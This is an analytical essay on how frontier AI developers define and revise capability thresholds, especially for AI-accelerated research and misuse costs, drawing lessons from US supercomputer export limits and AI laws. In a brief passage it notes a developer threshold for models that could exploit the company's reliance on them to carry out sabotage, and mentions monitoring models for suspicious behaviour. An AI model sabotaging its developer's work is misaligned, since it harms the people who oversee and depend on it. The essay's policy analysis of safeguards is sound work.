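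The price ceiling probably makes little difference at present. Redwood Research estimates that AI costs about 3% as much as human labour on long tasks, so the AI equivalent of the researcher in the example would cost about $30,000 a year, far below the $5 million ceiling. Models remain below the threshold because they can't yet do all of the work. The ceiling would matter if the first system able to do everything needed a huge amount of computing, but even then it might not matter for long. A cost of $20 million would drop below $5 million in less than four months if it fell by 66% a quarter, the rate Roodman and Emberson found for newly reached benchmark scores.

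The cost test also doesn't measure speed. If the $20 million system finished a year's research in a month, a developer in a close race might pay for it. The system would fail the cost test even though it could greatly speed up AI development.

### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic's pace test could cover such a system because it concerns the whole company's progress and doesn't specify a price. Cheaper AI affects the result only if the company uses it to do research faster, so a price cut should change the result only when it also changes the danger.

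The test requires "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, which Anthropic defines as making two years' progress in one. In its example, computing and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain.

Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. By its figures, if AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, and computing still grows threefold in a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to bring the total to 81-fold. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so a 27-fold improvement is three years of progress in one. Algorithmic progress would therefore have to triple in pace for overall progress to double.

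The doubling must plausibly be due in large part to automating research or engineering. If Anthropic doubled its pace by hiring more people or buying more chips, that wouldn't meet the test.

Google also has a level based on pace, which a model reaches if developers have used it to make AI progress "substantially" faster than "historical rates". Google doesn't specify how much faster, or which years count as historical. If progress sped up by 30% a year, it would be about 2.2 times as fast after three years, but never more than 30% faster than the year before. A developer that kept updating the historical rate might never see a substantial acceleration.

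### OpenAI's comparisons with 2024

OpenAI avoids that problem by using 2024 as a fixed reference year. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, relative to their "2024 baseline". This threshold concerns productivity, which Anthropic excludes, and sets no limit on price, so a model can reach it even if running the model costs more than hiring the engineers.

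A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must be sustainable for several months.

This is a much higher bar than Anthropic's. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. Five times the normal pace would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year, compared with 81-fold at Anthropic's threshold. It is also a late signal, and OpenAI itself calls it a "lagging indicator". If OpenAI needed three months to confirm that the pace was sustainable, it would by then have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 rate. The superhuman scientist is supposed to give an earlier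 warning.

OpenAI has records of when it finished its 2024 models, so its baseline is easier to reconstruct than the 2021 baseline for biology. Judging what counts as equal progress is harder. o3 scored higher than o1 on tests that later models may answer almost perfectly, so OpenAI would have to decide how large a gain on newer, harder tests is equivalent. Comparing productivity is even less certain, because OpenAI's staff and their work have changed since 2024.

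### Anthropic's rewordings in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic had two research thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for a dramatic acceleration in progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. By April, the policy no longer had an entry-level threshold. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, but the July version doesn't include any.

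The February 2026 rewrite defined acceleration as AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress, and replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate while AI is helping, so Anthropic has to estimate it.

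In July, Anthropic considered a case that this wording handled badly. Progress from other sources might slow down, perhaps because computing power grows more slowly or researchers run out of easy ideas, while AI makes up the difference. The overall pace could then be double what it would have been without AI, even though it hadn't increased. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count, because the trend might well continue if the two effects kept cancelling out. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. In the July changelog, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

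Anthropic therefore added a second comparison. Progress must now also be double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has observed without significant AI help, over at least three generations of models. Since July, the trend has also had to seem "likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas the April text required only that it "could lead" to it.

The next table applies only the numerical comparisons. In every case, the fastest earlier pace without AI help was a ninefold gain per year.

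| Case | Gain without AI help | Actual gain | Double under the April text? | Double under the July text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 3-fold | 9-fold | yes | no |
| AI more than offsets a slowdown | 3-fold | 27-fold | yes | no |
| AI doubles the usual pace | 9-fold | 81-fold | yes | yes |
| Progress speeds up for other reasons | 81-fold | 81-fold | no | no |

Anthropic made the change because of the case in the first row, and its argument seems sound there. But the July text also excludes the second row, where progress is 1.5 times as fast as ever before and AI accounts for two-thirds of it (on a logarithmic scale, where 81-fold is twice 9-fold). Anthropic's argument about a steady trend doesn't apply to that case. The company could still count the threshold as met if it expected the pace to reach 81-fold.

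Even in the first row, a company whose progress depends this heavily on AI may find it hard to supervise the work. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could use the company's reliance on them and their access to sensitive systems to carry out sabotage. That separate threshold makes it easier to defend using the research threshold only for acceleration.

The added comparison partly restores what Anthropic removed in April, since it again measures progress against a past pace. AI's help can't raise this baseline, provided that Anthropic correctly identifies which models it developed without significant AI help. If it mistakenly includes a period that AI sped up, the baseline will be too high and the threshold harder to reach.

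### The tests in use

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 have depended heavily on what it thought was causing faster progress. It reported a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores for Claude Mythos Preview compared with Opus 4.6. The gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold mainly because, in daily work, the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones.

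Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, as recounted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but it thought its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would raise the annual gain from ninefold to 76-fold, while a factor of 2 would raise it to 81-fold. If the baseline rate was overestimated by only 2%, the true factor would be above 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

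When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers. It also found that the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends", and METR's testing was consistent with this assessment. But a model that matches the current trend can still contribute to a dangerous acceleration if earlier models have already made that trend faster.

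On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It also said there that the model didn't seem close to replacing all of its researchers at a competitive cost, so the factor-of-five clause apparently played no part in the conclusion.

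The two documents are compatible because Anthropic's pace test applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Relying on expectations allows an earlier warning, since the research behind a new model is already finished when its test scores come in. In its prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't specified which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publishing forecasts of how future models would perform.

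At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and externally reviewed risk reports. Anthropic had said by November 19 that part of its policy was activated, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report based on the *Financial Times*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

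Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before training. The steps that the policy lists for the company at this threshold don't include a delay.

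Anthropic promises to delay development in some cases when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. One such case is when it is clearly ahead of every competitor. In November, it determined that it had met the threshold but didn't name a model that had crossed it, so outsiders can't tell whether those promises now apply.

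## Ways to revise a threshold or hold it steady

AI developers have been revising their thresholds for about three years. The US government spent far longer revising a limit on which computers companies could export, and auditors publicly examined many of its decisions.

### Export limits on computers

The United States has restricted sales of powerful computers since the early Cold War because they are useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. By the 1990s, an exporter needed a licence for any machine above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit wasn't defined by cost, but falling costs changed its effect because ordinary buyers could soon afford speeds that had once required a supercomputer.

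The next table shows how the limit rose, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006). The figures from 1996 onward are the limits for countries such as China and Russia.

| Year | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
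| Late 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit. If the government had kept that limit, a rule meant for a few supercomputers would have covered most new desktops.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gave "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry" as the reason for the rise in late 2000. The 1996 limits had more analysis behind them. The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned a Stanford study, *Building on the Basics*, in which Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) calculated a range within which a limit could work.

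The bottom of their range was the speed of machines whose spread governments could no longer control, because manufacturers sold large numbers of them through many dealers and buyers could easily upgrade them. The top was the lowest speed above this that an important military use required. A limit below the range would burden exporters without stopping anyone, and a limit above it would let rivals buy what they needed. If machines that governments couldn't control became fast enough for every important use, no limit would make sense.

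In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military research uses started at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of battlefield uses at about 10,000, so by this forecast the bottom of the range would pass both levels within five years. They recommended recalculating the range at least every 12 months because officials had tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up. A 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

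### Did the limit follow the market or the danger?

GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, repeatedly criticised how officials justified these increases. Its *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence that machines of a given speed were uncontrollable. The study suggested, for instance, that machines became difficult to track once manufacturers had sold somewhere between 200 and several thousand. Nor had anyone assessed what rival countries could do with faster computers, and the Defense Department made no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to.

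A law of November 1997 already required the president to justify each increase to Congress with a report on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. In *Export Controls*, GAO reviewed the limits announced in July 1999 but couldn't assess the justification for them because officials hadn't defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". In *Export Controls* (2001), it found that year's increase inadequately justified.

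The government based the 2002 increase on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which ran at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten companies that were supposed to be making these servers and found that only one was (*Export Controls*, 2002). The forecast had come from the industry, and the Commerce Department hadn't formally checked it. Defense officials told GAO that the administration chose the limit based on the market and on what it thought it could control, rather than on military uses. Yet machines at or below the new limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

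The State Department replied that controls no longer worked because countries could link ordinary computers. The combined ratings of 16 of the fastest ordinary desktops of 2004 would have reached 190,000 MTOPS. But a Defense Department analysis had found that linked machines did not match a single high-performance computer. GAO was right that officials had relied on an unchecked forecast, but this doesn't show that the previous limit of 85,000 MTOPS would have worked for much longer.

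Officials were in effect using a moving baseline. They kept updating their estimate of what buyers could get elsewhere, but did much less to update their estimate of what a rival could do with the machines. A developer could make the same mistake if it lowered C_0, the cost of causing a harm without its model, each time a competitor released a model, but didn't consider how many more people could now afford to cause that harm.

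### Changing the measure

The unit of measurement, MTOPS, also went out of date. It counted simple operations that cheap chips had become good at for multimedia, so it could overstate their performance on scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also understated the advantage of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more useful for national security work.

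In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) corrected the measure of computer performance by replacing MTOPS with weighted teraflops. This unit counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector machines and 0.3 for others. The rule also loosened the control by setting a new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, which allowed about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for an ordinary one. The bureau chose this level partly because China already had powerful clusters of ordinary computers, and it expected to receive fewer licence applications.

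The rule also shows that officials can easily overlook related figures when they revise a limit. One clause exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review. From 1998 the exemption covered nothing, because the main limit had risen to 2,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the 500 MTOPS figure when they raised the main limit. A developer that rewrites a threshold could likewise leave its indicative test scores or token budgets out of date.

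Computers kept getting faster under the new unit, and in December 2009 the countries that coordinate these controls agreed to raise the limit again. The US president's report to Congress followed in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. More recent US limits on AI chips have the same problem. *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that a few general-purpose processors had crossed those limits, largely because designers were making them better at AI work.

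### Two limits in AI law

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own chips or a large discount couldn't have claimed a lower figure. From 2027, a state agency would have set the number of operations, but the $100 million would have changed only with California's consumer price index.

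That index doesn't track the price of computing. If a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, as Epoch AI estimated, a $100 million training run would cost about $30 million three years later. With consumer prices rising 3% a year, the limit would have risen to about $109 million. A run would then need about 3.6 times as much computing as the original to exceed the limit, and better algorithms would allow even more capable models below it. The limit would have been a poor marker of danger, though it would have worked better as a way to exempt developers without $100 million to spend.

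The European Union's AI Act bases its threshold on computing alone. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission must amend this figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, given changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council can block an amendment.

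It isn't clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing also lets more developers exceed it with models well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission has to decide whether the threshold should mark a constant level of danger or identify the most advanced models.

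### The opening example under six remedies

Developers can also handle changing costs in several ways. In the first section's example, an actor has $100,000. At release, causing the harm costs $400,000 with the model (C_M) and $1 million without it (C_0). C_M halves every year, and C_0 does too if the baseline moves.

| Remedy | When the threshold is first met | When the model drops back below it |
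|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 2 years after release | Never |
| Moving baseline | 2 years | After 3 years and 4 months |
| Moving baseline plus a limit on accumulated change | 1 year | Never |
| Results at several budgets | 5 months to more than 5 years, depending on the budget | Depends on the baseline |
| Limit on estimated risk | About 1 year and 3 months, or 1 year and 9 months on a moving baseline | Never in this example |
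| Fixed baseline with six-monthly tests and a safety margin | 18 months | Never |

With a fixed baseline, testers have to estimate what the harm would cost with the tools of a past year. This gets harder over time, and progress outside AI can make a model look more dangerous than it is. With a moving baseline, testers need an up-to-date estimate of how much rival models can help an attacker. The main problem is that the threshold can stop applying just as more people become able to cause the harm. The Itanium forecast suggests a second problem, which is that a developer might count a rival model that isn't available yet. Counting only tools that testers can obtain and run on the day of the assessment would avoid this.

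#### A limit on accumulated change

A developer that prefers a moving baseline could add a second condition based on the total fall in cost since a fixed starting point. In the example, this condition requires safeguards once the harm costs $200,000 or less, a fifth of the original $1 million. The cost with the model falls to that level after one year, a year before the actor can afford the harm, and the condition still applies after the moving-baseline threshold lapses. The second condition would also prevent risk creep, because many small reductions would eventually add up to the limit.

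The moving baseline remains useful when defences improve. In the earlier example, a model gets around suppliers' new vetting and brings the cost of a harm back to $90,000. The accumulated change is zero, but comparison with the moving baseline shows that the model has made the harm affordable again.

This remedy requires a record of the starting cost and of every later reduction, including those caused by other developers' models. Companies may disagree about the total if each keeps its own record. They would also have to decide whether cheaper laboratory equipment counts. Once the total reaches the limit, every later model that keeps the cost that low needs safeguards, so developers will want to restart the count from a more recent date. A restart would bring back risk creep, so an outside body should have to approve it.

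#### Several budgets instead of one

A developer could report results for several budgets, so that readers can see which actors a model helps and when.

| Budget | Threshold first met | Lapses on a moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 5 months | 1 year and 9 months |
| $100,000 | 2 years | 3 years and 4 months |
| $30,000 | 3 years and 9 months | 5 years and 1 month |
| $10,000 | 5 years and 4 months | 6 years and 8 months |

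This addresses the first section's objection that an actor with $30,000 may still depend on a model after the $100,000 threshold has lapsed. But the chosen budgets can leave gaps. For about three months before the end of the second year, the model meets none of the four thresholds on a moving baseline, even though an actor with $200,000 would depend on it. Avoiding gaps in this example requires each budget to be no more than 2.5 times the next lower one, because C_0 is always 2.5 times C_M.

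Publishing estimated ranges for C_M and C_0 would avoid the problem, since readers could then compare them with any budget. Testers would need to know how results change with spending, which AISI has already measured for token budgets in cyber tests. Measuring this in a laboratory would be much more expensive. Attackers might also learn from the published estimates which harms have become affordable, so a developer might have to give some of the figures only to regulators or outside reviewers.

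Someone still has to decide which result requires safeguards. A developer that reports four results and acts on whichever one it likes has weakened its commitment, even though it has published more information.

#### A limit on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, a developer might decide that its model must not raise the probability of a certain cyberattack by more than a given number of percentage points. It would then map the steps by which the model could lead to that harm, find the abilities that would push the risk above the limit, and use those abilities as its capability thresholds.

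To apply this to the example, suppose ten groups would be willing to cause the harm and could pay $100,000 for it. If the price halves, twice as many groups can pay. Each has a 0.1% chance per year of trying and succeeding. The annual risk R at a price C is then roughly

R(C) = 1% × $100,000 / C.

| Years after release | Risk with the model | Added risk, fixed baseline | Added risk, moving baseline |
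|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| 2 | 1% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 4% | 3.9 points | 2.4 points |

If the limit is 0.5 added points, the model exceeds it during the second year on either baseline. With a fixed baseline, the corresponding capability threshold is the ability to reduce the cost of causing the harm to about $167,000.

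The moving baseline no longer lapses. It lapsed in the first section because that section considered only one budget. The model still cuts the cost by 60% compared with other tools, but as both costs fall, more groups can afford to cause the harm only with the model. This result assumes that cheaper harm keeps attracting more attackers. If everyone willing to cause the harm could already pay for it without the model, a lower price would add no risk by this formula.

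The weakness of this remedy is that it relies on rough estimates. If the assumed number of attackers is ten times too low, the model already exceeds the limit at release. If it is ten times too high, the model stays within the limit for more than four years. A tenfold error seems quite possible, given how little anyone knows about such attackers.

Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are unreliable and warn that companies may be tempted to produce low ones. They therefore recommend that developers use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They argue that stating an acceptable level of risk in advance would discourage companies from waiting until they have a model to release and then deciding that its risk is acceptable. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide what risks the public should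 accept.

A risk limit applied in this way gives a developer a reason to revise a capability threshold. If new evidence doubled the estimated number of attackers, the threshold in the example would rise from $167,000 to about $286,000, while the limit on added risk would stay at 0.5 points. Readers could check whether the new evidence justified the change.

#### Re-testing with a safety margin

Re-testing can accompany any of these remedies. A developer has to act before C_M reaches the budget, with enough time for the next test and for putting safeguards in place. If B is the budget, f the factor by which the cost falls each year, T the years between tests and L the years needed to add safeguards, the warning level should be at least

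W = B × f^(T + L).

If the developer tests every six months and needs three months to add safeguards, and costs halve every year, the warning level is about $168,000. The cost is still above that level at the 12-month test, at $200,000, but has fallen below it by the 18-month test, at $141,000. The developer therefore starts adding safeguards six months before the actor can afford to cause the harm.

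The right margin depends on how fast costs fall. At the 40% annual fall that Zhu found for token prices, the warning level would be about $147,000. At the 13-fold annual fall that Roodman found for benchmark questions, it would be about $685,000, and the model would need safeguards on the day of release. The level must also be higher if testers don't find the cheapest method. If their method typically costs twice as much as the best one, they should double the warning level.

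Anthropic once set a sixfold margin, measured in effective compute rather than money, and dropped it a year later. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for a safety margin that allows for improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment, but developers choose its size. A developer could at least publish the rate it assumes and recalculate the margin when that rate changes.

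A sudden discovery can still lower the cost between scheduled tests. If a scaffold published just after the model's release cut the cost to a quarter, the model would meet the threshold immediately, up to six months before the next test. Re-testing also comes too late for an open-weight model.

### Who may revise, and when

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and required the company to publish a record of them. Board approval makes it harder for a product team to change a threshold during a launch. But the directors have a duty to the company, and without outside advice they may not notice that a technical rewording excludes a particular model.

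In the same policy, Anthropic promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. This is a sensible time to review the next threshold, because the company has just learned how well the last one worked. But reviewing only at upgrades would be too late, because costs can change a great deal before a model triggers one. In the example, the first review would come after two years, when the model had already met the threshold. Reviewing thresholds on a fixed date, as Goodman and colleagues recommended for export limits, would guard better against drift.

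Companies that sign the EU Code agree to assess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. When they update one, they must record how and why they changed it, with a version number and date. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) also requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

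A duty to give reasons is useful only if someone checks them. GAO published detailed criticism of the export limits for years, but could not stop or delay an increase. Congress required a delay between the president's report and the new limit, at first six months and later 60 days. Developers could adopt a similar rule by publishing a looser threshold at least 60 days before applying it to a new model. Stricter thresholds could take effect immediately. Such a rule would have prevented Anthropic from rewriting its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before reporting that a model fell short of it.

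Outside reviewers also need access to the evidence. METR could calculate how close Anthropic was to its research threshold because it had the unredacted report. To assess a revised threshold, reviewers would need the same access to the test results that led the company to change its wording, including results for unreleased models.

Making a threshold too hard to revise can keep a flawed measure in use. The 1995 Stanford study questioned how well MTOPS could distinguish the machines that mattered, but the unit remained in use until 2006, partly because Congress had written it into law. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls, but he kept them because the law required it. A developer or legislature can reduce this problem by making a threshold's purpose harder to change than its unit of measurement.

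### Telling a correction from a loosening

When a developer calls a revision a clarification, readers can test the claim by applying the old and new wording to the same models, using the same evidence and date. The date matters because a model may meet a threshold on one date but not the other, even if nobody changes the wording.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did something similar for some of its smaller limits in 2006. Officials found a chip that performed close to the old limit, calculated its score under the new formula and rounded up. For example, the old limit of 6 MTOPS was close to the performance of an Intel 386 processor, which gave a new limit of 0.00001 weighted teraflops. This changed the unit but kept the limit at about the same level for that kind of chip. For the main limit of 0.75, officials instead decided afresh which computers to control.

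A developer could apply both versions of the threshold to several recent models and a few invented borderline cases, then publish each result. There are four possible patterns.

| Result of the comparison | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Every case has the same classification | A clarification, at least for these cases |
| Some cases now meet the threshold and none drop out | A tightening |
| Some cases drop out and none are added | A loosening |
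| Some cases drop out and others are added | A change in what the threshold covers |

Loosening a threshold may still be justified if the old wording covered a harmless case by mistake. The developer should be able to explain why the threshold's original purpose didn't cover that case, and the explanation should apply to every case the new wording excludes. Anthropic's July 2026 change to its research threshold only partly meets this standard. Anthropic's reasoning covers AI that merely offsets a slowdown in progress, but the new wording also excludes a case in which AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast as before.

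Its rewrite of the threshold for novel weapons would probably count as a change in coverage. The May 2026 version added weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 but excluded models that help experts without replacing one. Mythos 5 probably met the February wording and didn't meet the May one, so the rewrite loosened the threshold for the model that mattered most at the time.

The comparison has to include the consequences of crossing the threshold. In 2026, Meta broadened its definition of a high-risk model but also stopped treating that rating as a reason not to release the model. The change in definition alone would look like a tightening, but the two changes together could result in more or less protection for a particular model.

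Another difficult case is a developer that adjusts a budget for falling prices. Suppose it halves the $100,000 budget each year so that the budget always buys the same amount of computing. Misusing the model costs $200,000 after one year, when the budget is $50,000, and $100,000 after two years, when the budget is $25,000, so the model never meets the threshold. The adjustment keeps the threshold constant in terms of computing but loosens it in terms of risk, because an actor who still has $100,000 can cause the harm after two years.

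### Should thresholds rise as defences improve?

One argument for raising thresholds is that society gets better at preventing or limiting harm. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers more carefully, hospitals can detect outbreaks sooner, and software companies can fix flaws faster. A model that would have been dangerous before these improvements may then add little risk, while its safeguards still obstruct legitimate users. The Frontier Model Forum points out that capability thresholds alone can fail to account for how a model's effect on society depends on the context in which it is used.

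A threshold that concerns the cost of causing a harm doesn't need new wording when defences improve, because that cost already reflects them. Suppose new checks add $150,000 to the cost in the example, however cheap AI becomes. C_M then never falls below $150,000, and the model never meets a $100,000 threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity works partly in this way, because the model has to succeed against hardened systems, which can get harder to attack. If a threshold concerns only whether a model can give certain instructions, its developer would have to rewrite it to account for better defences.

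One objection to raising a threshold because defences have improved is that defences are uneven and can fail. Screening by most DNA companies may not stop an attacker who finds one that doesn't screen, and a software patch doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it. A more capable model may also help attackers get around the defence that justified the higher threshold. If that defence fails after a developer has released a model under the higher threshold, the developer may be unable to undo the release, especially if it has published the weights.

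The export limits suggest a further reason for caution, since officials acted on a market forecast that turned out to be wrong. Developers would be similarly tempted to count defences that governments or companies have only promised. They should count a defence only once it is in place and they have tested whether the model can help someone defeat it. If a later test shows that the defence no longer works, the threshold should return to its earlier level. Under those conditions, raising a threshold can be reasonable, though the evidence would have to cover the places where the defence is weakest as well as the average.
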